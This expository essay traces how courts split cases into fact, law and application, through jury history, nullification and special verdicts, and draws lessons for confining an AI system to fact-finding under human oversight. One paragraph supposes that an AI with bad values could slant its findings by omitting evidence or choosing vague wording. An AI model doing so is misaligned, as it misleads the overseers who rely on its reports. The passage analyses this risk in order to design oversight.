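# Questions of fact and questions of law in jury trials and appeals, and what they teach about AI fact-finders

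## How courts divide a case into facts, law and application

Courts in common-law countries, such as the United States, England and Canada, sort the issues in a lawsuit into questions of fact and questions of law. A question of fact concerns what happened, including who did what, when, and in what state of mind. A question of law concerns what a legal rule is or means, apart from the particular case. *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice* (Nunn, 2021) illustrates the distinction with the prosecution of Clarence Earl Gideon. Whether Gideon robbed the Bay Harbor Pool Room in June 1961 is a question of fact. Whether the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gave him a right to a lawyer at his trial is a question of law, which testimony from witnesses at the pool room could not help answer.

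Most lawsuits also require someone to apply the law to the facts and decide who wins. Lawyers call this step application, and American courts still disagree about who should do it.

### Jury, trial judge and appellate court

A case begins in a trial court, which hears the evidence. The American federal system has 94 trial courts, called district courts, and 13 courts of appeals between them and the Supreme Court, according to the U.S. Courts' web page *Court Role and Structure*. In a jury trial, a group of citizens, who need no legal training, hears the witnesses and returns a verdict. A judge presides, decides which evidence the jury may hear, and gives jury instructions, which explain the legal rules jurors must follow in reaching their verdict.

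The Ninth Circuit's *Preliminary Instructions*, model wording for federal trial judges in the western states, describe the jury's work. Jurors find the facts from sworn testimony, exhibits, and anything the lawyers have agreed on or the judge has told jurors to accept. The lawyers' speeches are not evidence, and jurors may not research the case themselves. They have to weigh each witness's testimony by considering how well the witness could see and remember the events, whether the witness has a stake in the result, and whether other evidence contradicts it. Counting witnesses is not enough, since one believable witness may outweigh several doubtful ones.

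Jurors also draw inferences. In the model instructions' example, a person who wakes up to a wet sidewalk may conclude that it rained overnight, unless a garden hose explains the water better. A finding of fact is therefore a judgment under uncertainty, and the law deals with the remaining doubt through the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the side that bears the burden must persuade the jury that its claim is "more probably true than not true", and loses if it fails.

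The judge then tells the jurors to apply the law to the facts they find, whether or not they agree with that law. Jurors therefore both find the facts and apply the law, although people usually describe them only as finders of fact.

When there is no jury, the trial judge finds the facts, determines which law applies and applies it, as Newman (2026), a senior judge on a federal court of appeals, describes in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*. This is the normal arrangement for civil claims in England, including those over road accidents. Lawyers use "fact-finder" for whoever decides what happened, whether a jury, a judge sitting alone or some other official.

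Appellate judges read the trial record and the parties' arguments about it, but hear no witnesses. The U.S. Courts page describes their task as determining whether the trial court applied the law correctly, but they can also overturn a finding of fact if it looks wrong enough.

### Three steps in one judgment

In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankruptcy case, the Supreme Court separated facts, law and application unusually clearly. Lakeridge owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and its own parent company another $2.76 million. To reorganize over the bank's objection, it needed another creditor's consent. The parent's consent did not count, because bankruptcy law disregards the consent of an "insider". Kathleen Bartlett, a member of the parent's board, offered the parent's $2.76 million claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and consented to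 the plan. He and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship, and the bank argued that this made him an insider too.

Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, divided the bankruptcy judge's work into three parts:

1. **Stating the rule.** The judge needed a legal test for who counts as an insider. The part of the test that mattered was whether the sale took place at arm's length, meaning as if buyer and seller were strangers.
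2. **Finding the historical facts.** These are the facts about who did what, when, where, how and why, without the legal standard. The judge found that Rabkin bought the claim as a speculative investment after adequate checks, and that he and Bartlett lived in separate homes and managed their money separately.
3. **Applying the rule to the findings.** The judge had to decide whether those facts amounted to a sale as between strangers. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact: whether established facts satisfy a legal standard.

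The separation is useful because people can agree on much of this and still disagree about the result. Justice Kennedy joined the Court's opinion but thought the bankruptcy judge's answer was open to some doubt. The parent company had apparently not offered its claim to anyone else who might have paid more, which he thought could be a strong sign that the sale was not at arm's length. Someone could accept that view and still believe everything Rabkin and Bartlett said about their relationship.

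Kagan put the rule before the facts. A court can take them in either order, but somebody needs at least a rough idea of the rule before gathering evidence, since the rule determines which facts are worth finding. In *Lakeridge*, for example, nobody had to establish what kind of surgery Rabkin used to perform, because the rule didn't depend on it.

### The driver and the pedestrian

In a hypothetical case, a driver hits a pedestrian in the rain on a street with a 30 mph limit. The pedestrian sues for negligence, which in law means failing to use reasonable care to prevent harm. The pedestrian says the car was going 38 mph, and the driver says it was going 30. They also disagree about how far anyone could see that evening and whether the driver took reasonable care.

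The speed of the car is a historical fact. The jury has to settle on a figure, perhaps from a bystander's estimate, the length of the skid marks and the car's data recorder. Suppose it finds that the car was going 38. The legal effect of driving at that speed in a 30 zone is a question of law. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction on negligence, notes that a statute can fix what a reasonable person would do in a given situation. American states differ on whether breaking such a statute establishes negligence or only counts as evidence of it.

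Visibility is also a historical fact, though it takes more work to find. Newman points out that what looks like a single factual issue often consists of many smaller ones: where the witnesses stood, whether they had a clear line of sight, how much light there was, whether they remember accurately, and whether any of them has a reason to slant their testimony. Suppose the jury concludes that the driver could see about 150 feet ahead. It could then work out whether he could have stopped within that distance, and it would still be finding facts. If the driver needed 1.5 seconds to react, and the wet road gave the tires a friction coefficient of 0.45, the car would need about 190 feet to stop from 38 mph and about 133 feet from 30 mph. The driver could therefore have stopped within the 150 feet if he had been going 30 mph, but not at 38 mph.

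That comes very close to saying he drove carelessly, but it does not say so. The wording matters. "The driver could see 150 feet" is a historical fact. "Visibility was poor" is vaguer and favors the pedestrian. "Visibility was too poor for 38 mph" answers the question about reasonable care, though it is phrased as a remark about the weather.

The dispute over reasonable care involves both law and application. What reasonable care means is a question of law. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction, a person is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. A companion instruction for motorists, *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), adds that drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians and control their speed. Neither instruction mentions 38 mph or rain, so someone still has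 to apply the standard by deciding whether this driver, at this speed and with this much visibility, fell short of it.

| Dispute | Kind of question | Who answers in an American jury trial |
|---|---|---|
| Was the car doing 38 mph or 30? | Historical fact | Jury |
| How far could the driver see? | Historical fact | Jury |
| What is the legal effect of exceeding a 30 mph limit? | Law | Judge |
| What does "reasonable care" mean? | Law | Judge |
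| Did driving at 38 mph in that rain show a lack of reasonable care? | Application | Usually the jury |

### Coke's maxim and the step without an owner

Under a traditional maxim, judges do not answer questions of fact and jurors do not answer questions of law. Lawyers associate the Latin version, *ad quaestionem facti non respondent judices, ad quaestionem juris non respondent juratores*, with Sir Edward Coke, an English judge of the early seventeenth century. According to Nunn, lawyers have repeated the maxim for centuries as the general division of authority in the courtroom.

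The maxim works well enough for how fast the car was going, which the jury decides, and for what reasonable care means, which the judge decides. It doesn't make clear who decides whether the driver was careless. Two people could agree on everything a camera would have recorded and on every word of the judge's instructions and still disagree about that, so the question differs from both of the others.

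Judges and juries both have a decent claim to applying the law to the facts. Newman thinks application is a legal task, no matter how many factual disputes come before it, because applying a broad standard to particular facts makes its meaning more exact. But the jurors have heard the witnesses, and twelve ordinary people may understand a standard based on a reasonably careful person as well as a judge does.

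Giving application to the judge is difficult in practice. Newman sets out three ways a court could arrange the work. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, described one of them in 1881: the judge could instruct the jury in advance on the legal result of every set of facts it might find. Francis Bohlen, a scholar of accident law, replied in 1924 that nobody can foresee all the combinations. The driver's case supports his objection. Five possible speeds, five possible distances of visibility and four accounts of how the pedestrian stepped off the curb already require 100 instructions, and other facts, such as the condition of the brakes, would add more.

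Another way is for the jury to answer written questions about the facts and for the judge to then apply the law to the answers. This is manageable when only a few facts are in dispute, and Newman says it is relatively rare. The remaining way is for the judge to describe the law in general terms and leave the jury to apply it. This is the usual practice in negligence cases. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* quotes a court explaining that courts have mostly set no standard more precise than the reasonably prudent person because the same conduct might be ordinary care in one case and negligence in another.

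Even in negligence cases, the jury does not always get to apply the law to the facts. Under the California rule, the jury applies the standard only if "reasonable minds might differ" about the result. If the driver had been going 80 mph with his headlights off, a judge might well have decided the point without asking the jury. Judges have taken over much more of the application of law in other areas. Nunn observes that the Supreme Court has treated reasonableness as a question of fact in personal injury suits and as a question of law in cases about police conduct.

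### What turns on the label

Whether a court calls an issue "fact" or "law" affects who decides it at trial. If judges treated the driver's carelessness as a question of law, the pedestrian could not put it to a jury.

The label also affects how closely an appellate court will look at the answer. Lawyers use the term "standard of review" for how wrong a decision must look before a higher court may overturn it. Appellate judges decide questions of law afresh but defer to findings of fact. A driver who complains that the trial judge misdescribed reasonable care therefore has a better chance on appeal than one who complains that the jury believed the wrong witness about his speed. The losing side thus has a motive to present its grievance as legal, and the winning side has a motive to call it factual.

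Finally, law, fact and application differ in their effect on later cases. If an appellate court rules that breaking a speed limit is negligence in itself, the trial courts below it must follow that ruling for every driver. A finding that this car was doing 38 mph may stop the same driver from disputing his speed in another suit over the accident, but it has no bearing on any other driver's speed. A jury's application of the law doesn't bind later juries either. If one jury decides that 38 mph in heavy rain was careless, the next jury may hear of the same speed and the same rain and find for the driver, and neither has made a legal error. Nunn adds that the label can change how certain rules of evidence operate.

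### The question for AI systems

A proposal for overseeing AI systems would use the same division. An AI fact-finder would read the evidence and report the historical facts, and humans would state the rule and apply it. In the driver's case, the system might go through the camera footage, recorder data and witness statements and report 38 mph and 150 feet, but it would not report that the driver was careless. The idea appeals most to people who do not trust the system's values. A judgment about carelessness depends on how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable in exchange for faster travel, and a system with bad or unknown values could bring them into every judgment of that kind. People can check a reported speed against the footage, but they cannot check what the driver owed the pedestrian that way. If people could confine the system to fact-finding, they could use its ability to read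 large amounts of evidence without adopting its view of how people ought to behave. This might not work, since a system with the wrong values could also slant the findings, by leaving out a witness or by writing "poor visibility" where it could have written 150 feet.

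## The general verdict and the jury's power over the law

In the driver's case, the jury would probably announce only that the driver owed the pedestrian a sum of money, or that he owed nothing, without reporting 38 mph or 150 feet. Lawyers call this a general verdict, a decision for one side without separate findings or reasons. In a criminal trial it is "guilty" or "not guilty".

Suppose the jury finds for the driver. The jurors may have believed he was doing 30. They may have believed he was doing 38 and thought a careful person could drive at that speed in the rain. They may have misunderstood the judge and thought the pedestrian had to prove that the driver hit him on purpose. Or they may have understood the law, decided that the driver was careless, and let him off because they liked him. The verdict would be the same each time. Frank, a federal appeals judge, attacked general verdicts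 and quoted the procedure scholar Edson Sunderland, who counted three unknowns in each one: the facts, the law, and the application of the law to the facts. Nobody can trace a mistake in any of the three, because courts do not let jurors testify about how they reached their verdict.

Jurors probably make mistakes about the law often. Nepveu (2003), in *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"*, reviews studies in which jurors often recalled about 75 percent of the facts correctly, but the judge's instructions only about half the time. In mock trials, deliberation tended to correct jurors' errors about the facts but reinforce their errors about the instructions.

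Jurors can also understand an instruction and refuse to follow it. Lawyers call this jury nullification, usually when jurors acquit someone they believe to be guilty under the law. Criminal juries have the power to do this, since nobody can punish them for an acquittal, demand their reasons or overturn the result. If they also had a right to do it, defense lawyers could openly ask for it, judges could not tell jurors that they must follow the law, and a juror who planned to nullify could keep his seat. Jurors who have never heard of the power, and whose judge has told them to follow the law, are less likely to use it, so Frank went too far in thinking that a power nobody can control is the same as a right for all practical purposes.

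### Bushell's Case

English judges once fined jurors for verdicts they disliked. The decision that ended this practice arose from the 1670 trial of two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, at the Old Bailey in London. Constables had turned a group of Quakers out of their meeting house in Gracechurch Street, and prosecutors charged Penn and Mead with unlawful assembly in the street outside.

Four jurors at the trial of Penn and Mead refused to convict. According to Stern (2002) in *Between Local Knowledge and National Politics*, the jury went without food or drink, then found Mead not guilty and Penn guilty of "speaking in Gracechurch Street", but not to an unlawful assembly. The finding against Penn was close to a pure statement of historical fact. It did not help the prosecution, which needed an unlawful assembly, and the judge made the jurors deliberate again. They then acquitted both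 men.

The court fined each juror 40 marks and jailed them until they paid. *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England* (Phillips and Thompson, 1986) puts the fine at about £26. Stern, using figures for London jurors in the 1690s, estimates that this was less than a tenth of most jurors' wealth but, for all but the richest tenth, at least half their yearly income from renting out property. Some jurors paid, but Edward Bushell and three others refused and stayed in Newgate Prison. In November Bushell obtained a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring a prisoner before a court and justify holding him.

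The court had fined the jurors on two grounds, that they had acquitted against "full and manifest" evidence and that they had defied the judge's direction on the law. Chief Justice John Vaughan rejected both in *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*. On the first, he observed that two honest people can hear the same witness and draw opposite conclusions, just as two judges can read the same precedent differently. A juror who sincerely found the evidence weak had done nothing wrong, even if the judge thought it strong.

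Vaughan thought the charge of defying the judge on the law made no sense. A judge cannot say what the law requires in a disputed case until the facts are settled, which is the jury's job. He can only tell jurors to decide for the plaintiff if they find one set of facts and for the defendant if they find another. Jurors who return a general verdict do not disclose which facts they found, so nobody can show that they disobeyed. Vaughan wrote that the jury would be "but a troublesome delay" if a judge could settle the facts himself and fine jurors who refused to return the matching verdict.

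Vaughan imagined a case in which a judge could catch jurors deciding against the law. The judge might ask them what facts they had found, tell them which side the law favored on those facts, and then hear them decide for the other side. Vaughan would not allow a fine even then, because jurors may change their answers until the court records the verdict. In an ordinary general verdict, he wrote, they "resolve both law and fact complicately", meaning that they decide the two together.

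He also argued that jurors came from the neighborhood and might know things about the case that the judge did not. This was a poor argument by 1670. The historian John Langbein, whom Stern quotes, calls it "dishonest nonsense", since the English had stopped drawing jurors from the immediate locality in the previous century. The argument about conditional instructions does not depend on it. The judges may also have had a political motive. 6KBW's *Bufflehead and coxcomb*, a post from a London barristers' chambers, notes that people at the time suspected them of giving up the practice because it had angered Parliament.

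Stern traces the idea that jurors were entitled to ignore the law to the pamphleteers of the early 1680s. Vaughan himself never claimed it. The government was prosecuting its Whig opponents for treason and seditious libel, grand juries full of Whigs were refusing to approve the charges, and the Whigs wanted a legal authority for those refusals. Press licensing had lapsed in 1679, so their version of *Bushell's Case* spread quickly. But Langbein thinks the decision took about a century to expand what juries did, because judges could still comment on the evidence, stop a trial before the verdict, send jurors back to reconsider, or seek a royal pardon for someone they thought the jury had wrongly convicted.

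### Seditious libel

Judges could no longer fine jurors, but they could still narrow the question they put to the jury. They did this most firmly in prosecutions for seditious libel, the crime of publishing something likely to stir up hostility to the government. The facts in these cases were often easy to prove. A printer's name might be on the title page, and everyone might know which minister a blank or a nickname stood for. The main dispute was whether the words were criminal.

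The judges kept that question for themselves. According to vLex's report of *The King against E. Topham*, a libel case, the trial judge left the jury to decide the two questions that "generally arise": whether the defendant had published the paper, and whether the words meant what the prosecution said they meant. If the jury answered yes to both, it was supposed to convict.

In 1783 William Shipley, the dean of St Asaph in Wales, had a dialogue printed in which his brother-in-law argued for parliamentary reform. According to vLex's *The whole Proceedings on an Indictment in the Case of the King*, Shipley was tried at Shrewsbury in August 1784, before Justice Buller. The jurors found him guilty of publishing, but added that they did not find whether the dialogue was a libel. The dean's barrister, Thomas Erskine, took the dispute over this verdict to the Court of King's Bench.

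Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ruled against him, in a judgment that appears in *Records of Judicial Cases*. He treated Coke's maxim about judges and jurors as having no exceptions. He said that jurors do not know the law and do not swear to decide it. If they try, they have only "their affections and wishes" to go by, and even a correct answer is correct by chance. He argued more persuasively that if every jury could decide for itself what counted as a libel, no lawyer could tell a client whether a paper was safe to print. Nor could anyone review a jury's decision on the law, as the House of Lords could review a judge's. Mansfield admitted that jurors had the power to decide the law anyway, but he left their use of it to God and their consciences.

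Erskine thought jurors had a "constitutional, legal right" to acquit. Neuberger (2012), in *Lord Erskine and Trial by Jury*, quotes his reason, that the people "will not execute tyrannical law against themselves". *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries*, a tract on the same dispute, makes a tighter argument from Magna Carta's promise that nobody would be punished except by the judgment of his peers. Jurors who have decided only that a man printed something have not judged whether he committed a crime, yet the judge tells them to call him guilty.

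Erskine had the better argument, at least for this crime. Legal training does little to help anyone decide whether a dialogue about Parliament will make people rebel, and a printer in 1784 could hardly have predicted a judge's reading much better than a jury's. Mansfield's concern about legal certainty is more persuasive where judges have a settled rule to apply.

The prosecution let the dean's case drop, and in 1792 Parliament sided with Erskine. Under the Libel Act 1792, usually called Fox's Act, the jury could give a general verdict on "the whole matter". Judges could no longer direct jurors to convict merely because the prosecution had proved publication and meaning. They still gave the jury their opinion, as in other criminal cases, and jurors could still choose to find only the facts and leave the law to the court. If the jury convicted, the defendant could still ask the judges to throw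 out the case on legal grounds.

The judges still classed libel as a question of law, even though jurors now decided it. The trial judge said so in *The King v. Burdett* (1820), another judgment in *Records of Judicial Cases*. He had told the jurors that in his opinion the paper was a libel if the defendant had published it with the intent charged, and that they were to decide whether to adopt his opinion.

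The change did not always help defendants. Later in 1792 a jury convicted Thomas Paine of seditious libel for *The Rights of Man*, and insisted on giving its verdict before the prosecutor had finished his reply or the judge had summed up. Neuberger suspects the government packed the jury.

The judges' arrangement before 1792 separated fact from judgment very cleanly, so the jury's findings settled almost nothing. When the real dispute is about a standard, confining a fact-finder to the facts leaves the whole decision to whoever receives the findings. Erskine objected because he did not trust the people who would receive the jury's findings. Someone who distrusts an AI fact-finder's values has the opposite concern and would gladly take the normative question away from it.

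Confining jurors to questions of fact also depended on their cooperation. Mansfield conceded that where a case blended fact and law, only "the honesty of the jury" kept the two apart. Jurors who cared about the outcome could also influence it while answering only questions of fact. Theft of goods worth more than twelve pence could carry the death penalty in eighteenth-century England, and juries sometimes spared defendants by valuing obviously expensive goods at less than that. William Blackstone, the leading legal writer of the time, called this "pious perjury".

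### From *Brailsford* to *Sparf*

American courts at first gave jurors more authority over the law than Mansfield had. In *Georgia v. Brailsford* (1794), a rare jury trial in the Supreme Court, the two sides agreed on the facts and disputed only who was legally entitled to a debt. Chief Justice John Jay told the jurors that courts were normally the better judges of law, but that the jury still had a right "to determine the law as well as the fact in controversy". Stern lists similar statements by federal courts in Vermont in 1808, Maryland in 1815 and Virginia in 1817.

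The right to decide the law did not necessarily include a right to nullify it. A juror who decides what the law is may still feel bound to follow it, and some scholars read the early American cases that way. In practice, the two rights are hard to distinguish. A juror who thinks a statute is cruel can persuade himself that it does not mean what the judge says it means, and with a general verdict nobody would know.

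Most American courts gave up the doctrine during the nineteenth century. Their reasons, which Frank collects, resemble Mansfield's. They argued that the law would otherwise vary with the "prejudices" of each jury, and an act of Congress might be in force in one state and not in the next. The Supreme Court settled the matter for federal courts in *Sparf v. United States* (1895). Two sailors were on trial for murdering their ship's second mate, and the judge told the jury that nothing in the evidence would justify reducing the crime to manslaughter. When a juror asked about this, the judge replied that the jury had the "physical power" to return a manslaughter verdict but should take the law from the court. Justice Harlan, writing for the majority, approved the instruction. Jurors in federal criminal cases have a duty to apply the law as the judge states it, although a judge still may not order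 them to convict.

That is still broadly the American position. Nepveu describes nullification as a power jurors have, not a constitutional right. Courts protect the power indirectly, as in *United States v. Spock*, where an appeals court overturned convictions because the judge had put written questions to the jury. A few state courts have been friendlier to it. The Kansas Supreme Court has written of the jury's "time honored power" to return a verdict "in the teeth of the law and the facts". The Indiana Supreme Court has held that jurors may refuse to label someone a habitual offender even when nobody disputes the earlier convictions, though lower courts there have not required judges to tell jurors this.

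In *United States v. Thomas* (1997), a federal appeals court in New York disagreed and held that a judge may dismiss a juror who intends to nullify. But it made dismissal very difficult. The judge must keep the juror if there is any possibility that he simply finds the evidence weak, and may not pry into the deliberations to find out. The trial judge had not met that test, so the defendant got a new trial. As Stern observes, the appeals court's position is very close to Vaughan's conclusion.

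English judges cannot direct a jury to convict either. Neuberger, then President of the UK Supreme Court, said that even a perverse acquittal stands. He went further than most American judges would by describing refusal to convict under an unjust law as part of what juries are for.

### Mercy and lawlessness

Neuberger tells a story that is a better argument for nullification than most of the theory. A man's garden wall blocked the view of the road and had caused several serious accidents. He offered to rebuild it at his own expense, but the local council refused permission. Then his son died in an accident caused by the wall. The man pulled the wall down and built a safer one, and the council prosecuted him. The judge directed the jurors that the man had no defense in law and that no one could appeal a verdict of not guilty.

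Nobody disputed the facts or the rule in that case. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, and prosecutors do not always use good sense, so a last check by people who do not work for the state has some value. Lysander Spooner, an American abolitionist, went much further. In *An Essay on the Trial By Jury* (1852), he argued that jurors have a duty to treat every law they think unjust as invalid, since otherwise they are "mere tools" of the government. On that view, any twelve people could cancel a tax or a safety law for the defendant in front of them without having to explain why.

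Jurors can use the same power to protect people who deserve no mercy. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old, and a few months later the men described the killing to a magazine. The defense had argued that the body might not be Till's. The jurors may have believed this, or they may have decided that white men should not go to prison for killing a Black child. Because they returned a general verdict, the court record does not show which.

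## Special verdicts and written questions to the jury

A special verdict is a jury's written findings on separate issues, from which the judge enters judgment. In the driver's case, it could show whether the jurors believed he was driving at 38 mph or 30. Its modern supporters mostly wanted to use it to control juries, but medieval jurors used it to protect themselves.

English juries often had to say whether one person had "disseised" another, meaning wrongfully put him off his land. Jurors might know exactly what had happened and still be unsure whether it counted as disseisin. The Statute of Westminster II (1285) allowed them to report only the facts. Under the text reprinted in *Special Verdicts Under the Federal Rules* (Lipscomb, 1940), judges could not compel jurors to say "precisely whether it be disseisin", as long as the jurors told the truth about what was done and asked for the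 judges' help. Jurors could still give the legal answer "at their own peril".

Jurors risked the attaint, a procedure in which a second jury of twenty-four retried the first jury's verdict. If the second jury thought the verdict false, in fact or in law, the first jurors could lose their goods and go to prison, and officials could turn out their families, knock down their houses and plow up their meadows. Wicker, in the 1926 article *Special Interrogatories to Juries in Civil Cases*, thinks fear of the attaint did far more to develop the special verdict than any modesty among jurors about their knowledge of law.

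After the attaint became unworkable, judges wanted special verdicts more than jurors did. Some judges ordered juries to return them and enforced the orders with threats, punishment or a new trial. Others questioned jurors about general verdicts they had already given. English jurors resisted, and by Wicker's time they had won the right to return only a general verdict, even if the judge asked for more.

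### The missing fact

In the old special verdict, the jurors gave a narrative of the facts they had found, and the judges decided from that narrative alone who had won. Wicker quotes Sunderland as saying that judges had to treat every disputed fact missing from the verdict as "non-existent".

Suppose the jurors in the driver's case wrote that he was going 38 mph in the rain, that he could see 150 feet ahead, that the car needed 190 feet to stop, and that the pedestrian was crossing the road and suffered a broken leg. They forgot to write that the car hit her. The judge could not add that fact because finding facts was the jury's job, so the verdict could not support a judgment for the pedestrian. *Special Verdict Question That Can Be Decisive Only if Answered Negatively* (McKim, 1963) found that some courts went further and rejected verdicts that left out facts nobody disputed.

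Jurors could also fail by reporting evidence ("A bystander told us the car was going 38") or by stating a conclusion of law ("The driver was careless"). An acceptable verdict had to consist of the facts they found from the evidence, such as the car's speed, stated unambiguously. Twelve people without legal training had little chance of writing one unless a lawyer or judge supervised the drafting.

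A jury returned the most famous special verdict in English law under the direction of the trial judge, Baron Huddleston. In July 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank, leaving Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a sailor named Brooks and a boy named Richard Parker in an open boat. After almost three weeks, Dudley killed Parker with Stephens's agreement, and the three men ate him. The verdict came that November at Exeter, where Dudley and Stephens were tried for murder.

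In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jurors found that the men would probably have starved if they had not eaten the boy or one of themselves. The jurors said they were "ignorant" of whether the killing was murder and asked for the court's advice. Five judges, including Huddleston, decided that it was, and Coleridge delivered the judgment in December. The Crown later reduced the death sentences to six months in prison.

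The jurors disliked the likely result of their findings. *The Mignonette Case*, a newspaper report of the trial, records that they added a strong expression of sympathy and compassion for the prisoners' sufferings. They might have acquitted if they had been choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty", but by stating only the facts they gave up that chance to show mercy.

The jurors also went beyond the facts, finding that, "assuming any necessity to kill anybody", there was no greater necessity to kill the boy than one of the men. Whether killing can ever be necessary was the legal question in the case, and a witness could hardly have seen whether one person's death was more necessary than another's. The finding also hurt the defense because it made the choice of Parker look arbitrary.

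### Federal Rule 49

American lawmakers replaced the narrative with written questions. New York's procedural code of 1848 allowed a judge to ask the jury for written findings, and most states copied it. Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, adopted in 1938, gave judges two ways to use written questions. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 49. Special Verdict; General Verdict and Questions* has essentially the same text today.

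Rule 49(a) lets the judge require the jury to return only a special verdict, in which the jurors make a written finding on each issue of fact but do not say who wins. The judge can ask questions with short answers, give the jurors a set of possible findings to choose from, or use some other method. The judge must also explain as much as the jurors need to make the findings.

Rule 49(a) also covers issues that the questions leave out. A party who wants the jury to decide such an issue must say so before the jurors retire. A party who doesn't gives up the right to a jury on that issue, and the judge may decide it. If the judge makes no finding, the judge is presumed to have made one that fits the judgment. Lipscomb traces this solution to a Texas statute of 1897, and Wisconsin adopted a similar one ten years later. The pedestrian whose jury forgot to mention the collision would now win if there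 was evidence of it and the judge entered judgment for her.

A verdict form for the driver's case might look like this:

1. How fast was the car going when the pedestrian stepped into the road? ____ mph
2. How far ahead could the driver see? ____ feet
3. Was the driver negligent? Yes / No
4. If you answered yes to question 3, was the driver's negligence a substantial factor in causing the pedestrian's injuries? Yes / No
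5. If you answered yes to question 4, how much money would compensate the pedestrian? $____

Questions 1 and 2 are about historical facts. Jurors have to apply the standard of reasonable care to answer question 3, even though it looks just as simple. They need the judge's instruction on what negligence means, and they can misunderstand or ignore that instruction just as they can with a general verdict. If they answer 38 mph, 150 feet and "no", the form shows which facts they found, but not why they decided that driving like that wasn't negligent.

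The judge could strike out question 3 and decide negligence from the first two answers. But those answers, 38 mph and 150 feet, may not be enough, because the judge might also need to know whether the street lights were working, whether the pedestrian stepped out suddenly, and whether the driver braked. Someone has to foresee the need for these facts before the jury retires. Bohlen found the same difficulty, on a larger scale, in Holmes's scheme for instructing juries in advance.

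A narrower question 3 may still contain the standard. "Did the driver keep a proper lookout?" sounds more factual than "Was the driver negligent?", but "proper" means what a reasonably careful driver would have done. "Was the driver looking at the road?" leaves out the standard, but a "yes" would not establish that he looked carefully enough. Anyone who writes questions for an AI fact-finder would also have to watch for words like "proper".

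Older law strictly limited the content of written questions. Wicker quotes a 1908 Connecticut decision that required each question to concern a single disputed fact and barred questions that called for a conclusion of law or a mere piece of evidence. A judge who applied this rule strictly might have struck out question 3 as too close to a conclusion of law and question 2 as too close to mere evidence. In practice, American judges treat negligence as an issue of fact for this purpose and regularly ask juries about it.

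### When the answers conflict

Under Rule 49(b), the jury returns a general verdict and also answers written questions, which may cover only one or two of the issues. The answers serve as a check on the verdict. If they are consistent with each other and with the verdict, the judge enters judgment.

Suppose the jury in the driver's case finds for the pedestrian but answers "no" to question 3. The answers are consistent with one another but not with the verdict, so the judge may enter judgment for the driver based on the answers, send the jurors back to reconsider, or order a new trial. Now suppose the jurors also answer "yes" to question 4. They have said both that the driver was not negligent and that his negligence caused the injuries. Because these answers contradict each other, the judge may not enter judgment and must either send the jurors back or order a new trial.

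Rule 49(a) has no instructions for conflicting answers in a special verdict, which has no general verdict to compare them with. Federal judges rely on *Gallick v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad* (1963), although that case came to the Supreme Court from an Ohio state court. An insect bit James Gallick while he was working near a stagnant pool on the railroad's land, where dead rats and pigeons had collected. The bite became infected, and he eventually lost both legs.

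The jury found that the railroad had been negligent about the pool, but also that it had no reason to expect the pool to lead to such an injury. These answers appear to contradict each other, since negligence depends on failing to guard against a foreseeable danger. Justice White, writing for the majority, held that judges must reconcile a jury's answers if a fair reading allows it. He thought the jurors could have meant that nobody would have expected harm as severe as Gallick's. The railroad did not need to foresee the full extent of the harm to be liable, so Gallick could keep his verdict.

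This is a sensible way to avoid pointless retrials, but it gives the judges some influence over the findings. By the time of an appeal, the jurors have gone home and nobody can ask them what they meant. Jurors who had decided that the railroad could not have foreseen any harm would have written the same answer, and in that case the railroad should have won.

### Skidmore and the case for special verdicts

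*Skidmore v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad* (1948), the source of Frank's attack on general verdicts, was another claim by a railroad worker. The railroad had sent him to work around a car without clearing the snow and ice from under it. The jury awarded him $30,000. The jurors were supposed to reduce the award if the worker had been partly to blame, but they did not say whether they had done so, and Frank had to assume they had. The railroad complained that the trial judge had refused its request for a special verdict.

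Frank argued for special verdicts mainly because they would free jurors from having to master the law. Sunderland, whom he quotes, called jurors "second-hand dealers in law" and thought twelve of them could misunderstand more law in a minute than a judge could explain in an hour. Appellate courts nevertheless assume that jurors follow instructions exactly. If a judge gets a fine point wrong in the instructions, the case may be retried before another jury, which may understand the corrected version no better. Frank cited a claim that faulty instructions were the largest single source of reversals. With a special verdict, the judge can leave most of the law out of the instructions. McKim adds that if the judge then applies the wrong rule to the jury's findings, an appellate court can correct the result without a new trial.

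Sunderland also expected written questions to improve the jury's findings. Jurors who must answer separate questions about speed and visibility have to at least discuss both. By contrast, people who had interviewed jurors after general verdicts reported that some juries had never considered the main issues. A juror who would go along with a large, unjustified award might also balk at signing a specific statement he knew to be false.

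These are good arguments for asking about facts, but they are weaker for question 3 on the driver's form, which asks whether he was negligent. The jury still needs the instruction on reasonable care to answer it, and the judge can still get that instruction wrong.

Frank mentioned a more basic objection, which opponents had raised against making judges write separate findings when they sit without a jury. They argued that someone who hears live testimony forms an impression of the whole case, which may be sound even if it can't be broken down into findings and conclusions without distortion. Frank thought the objection had some force, perhaps more for juries than for judges, because with a special verdict the jury forms the impression and the judge has to act on fragments of it. He still preferred special verdicts, but the railroad lost because Rule 49 let the trial judge refuse one "for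 any reason or no reason whatever".

Maine's highest court warned in 1868 that special findings might "embarrass" a case as often as they clarified it. According to the Maine courts' notes to Rule 49, judges there took the advice and rarely used special findings. The Alabama courts' comments on their version of the rule discourage using anything but a general verdict in routine, simple cases.

### Jurors who can guess the result

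Frank hoped that jurors who knew less law would also be less biased. If they did not know which side an answer would help, they could not choose answers to favor the side they liked. For this reason, many American courts treated it as an error for a judge to tell jurors the legal effect of an answer. A Wisconsin judge explained in 1895 that telling them would "almost necessarily defeat the object" of a special verdict.

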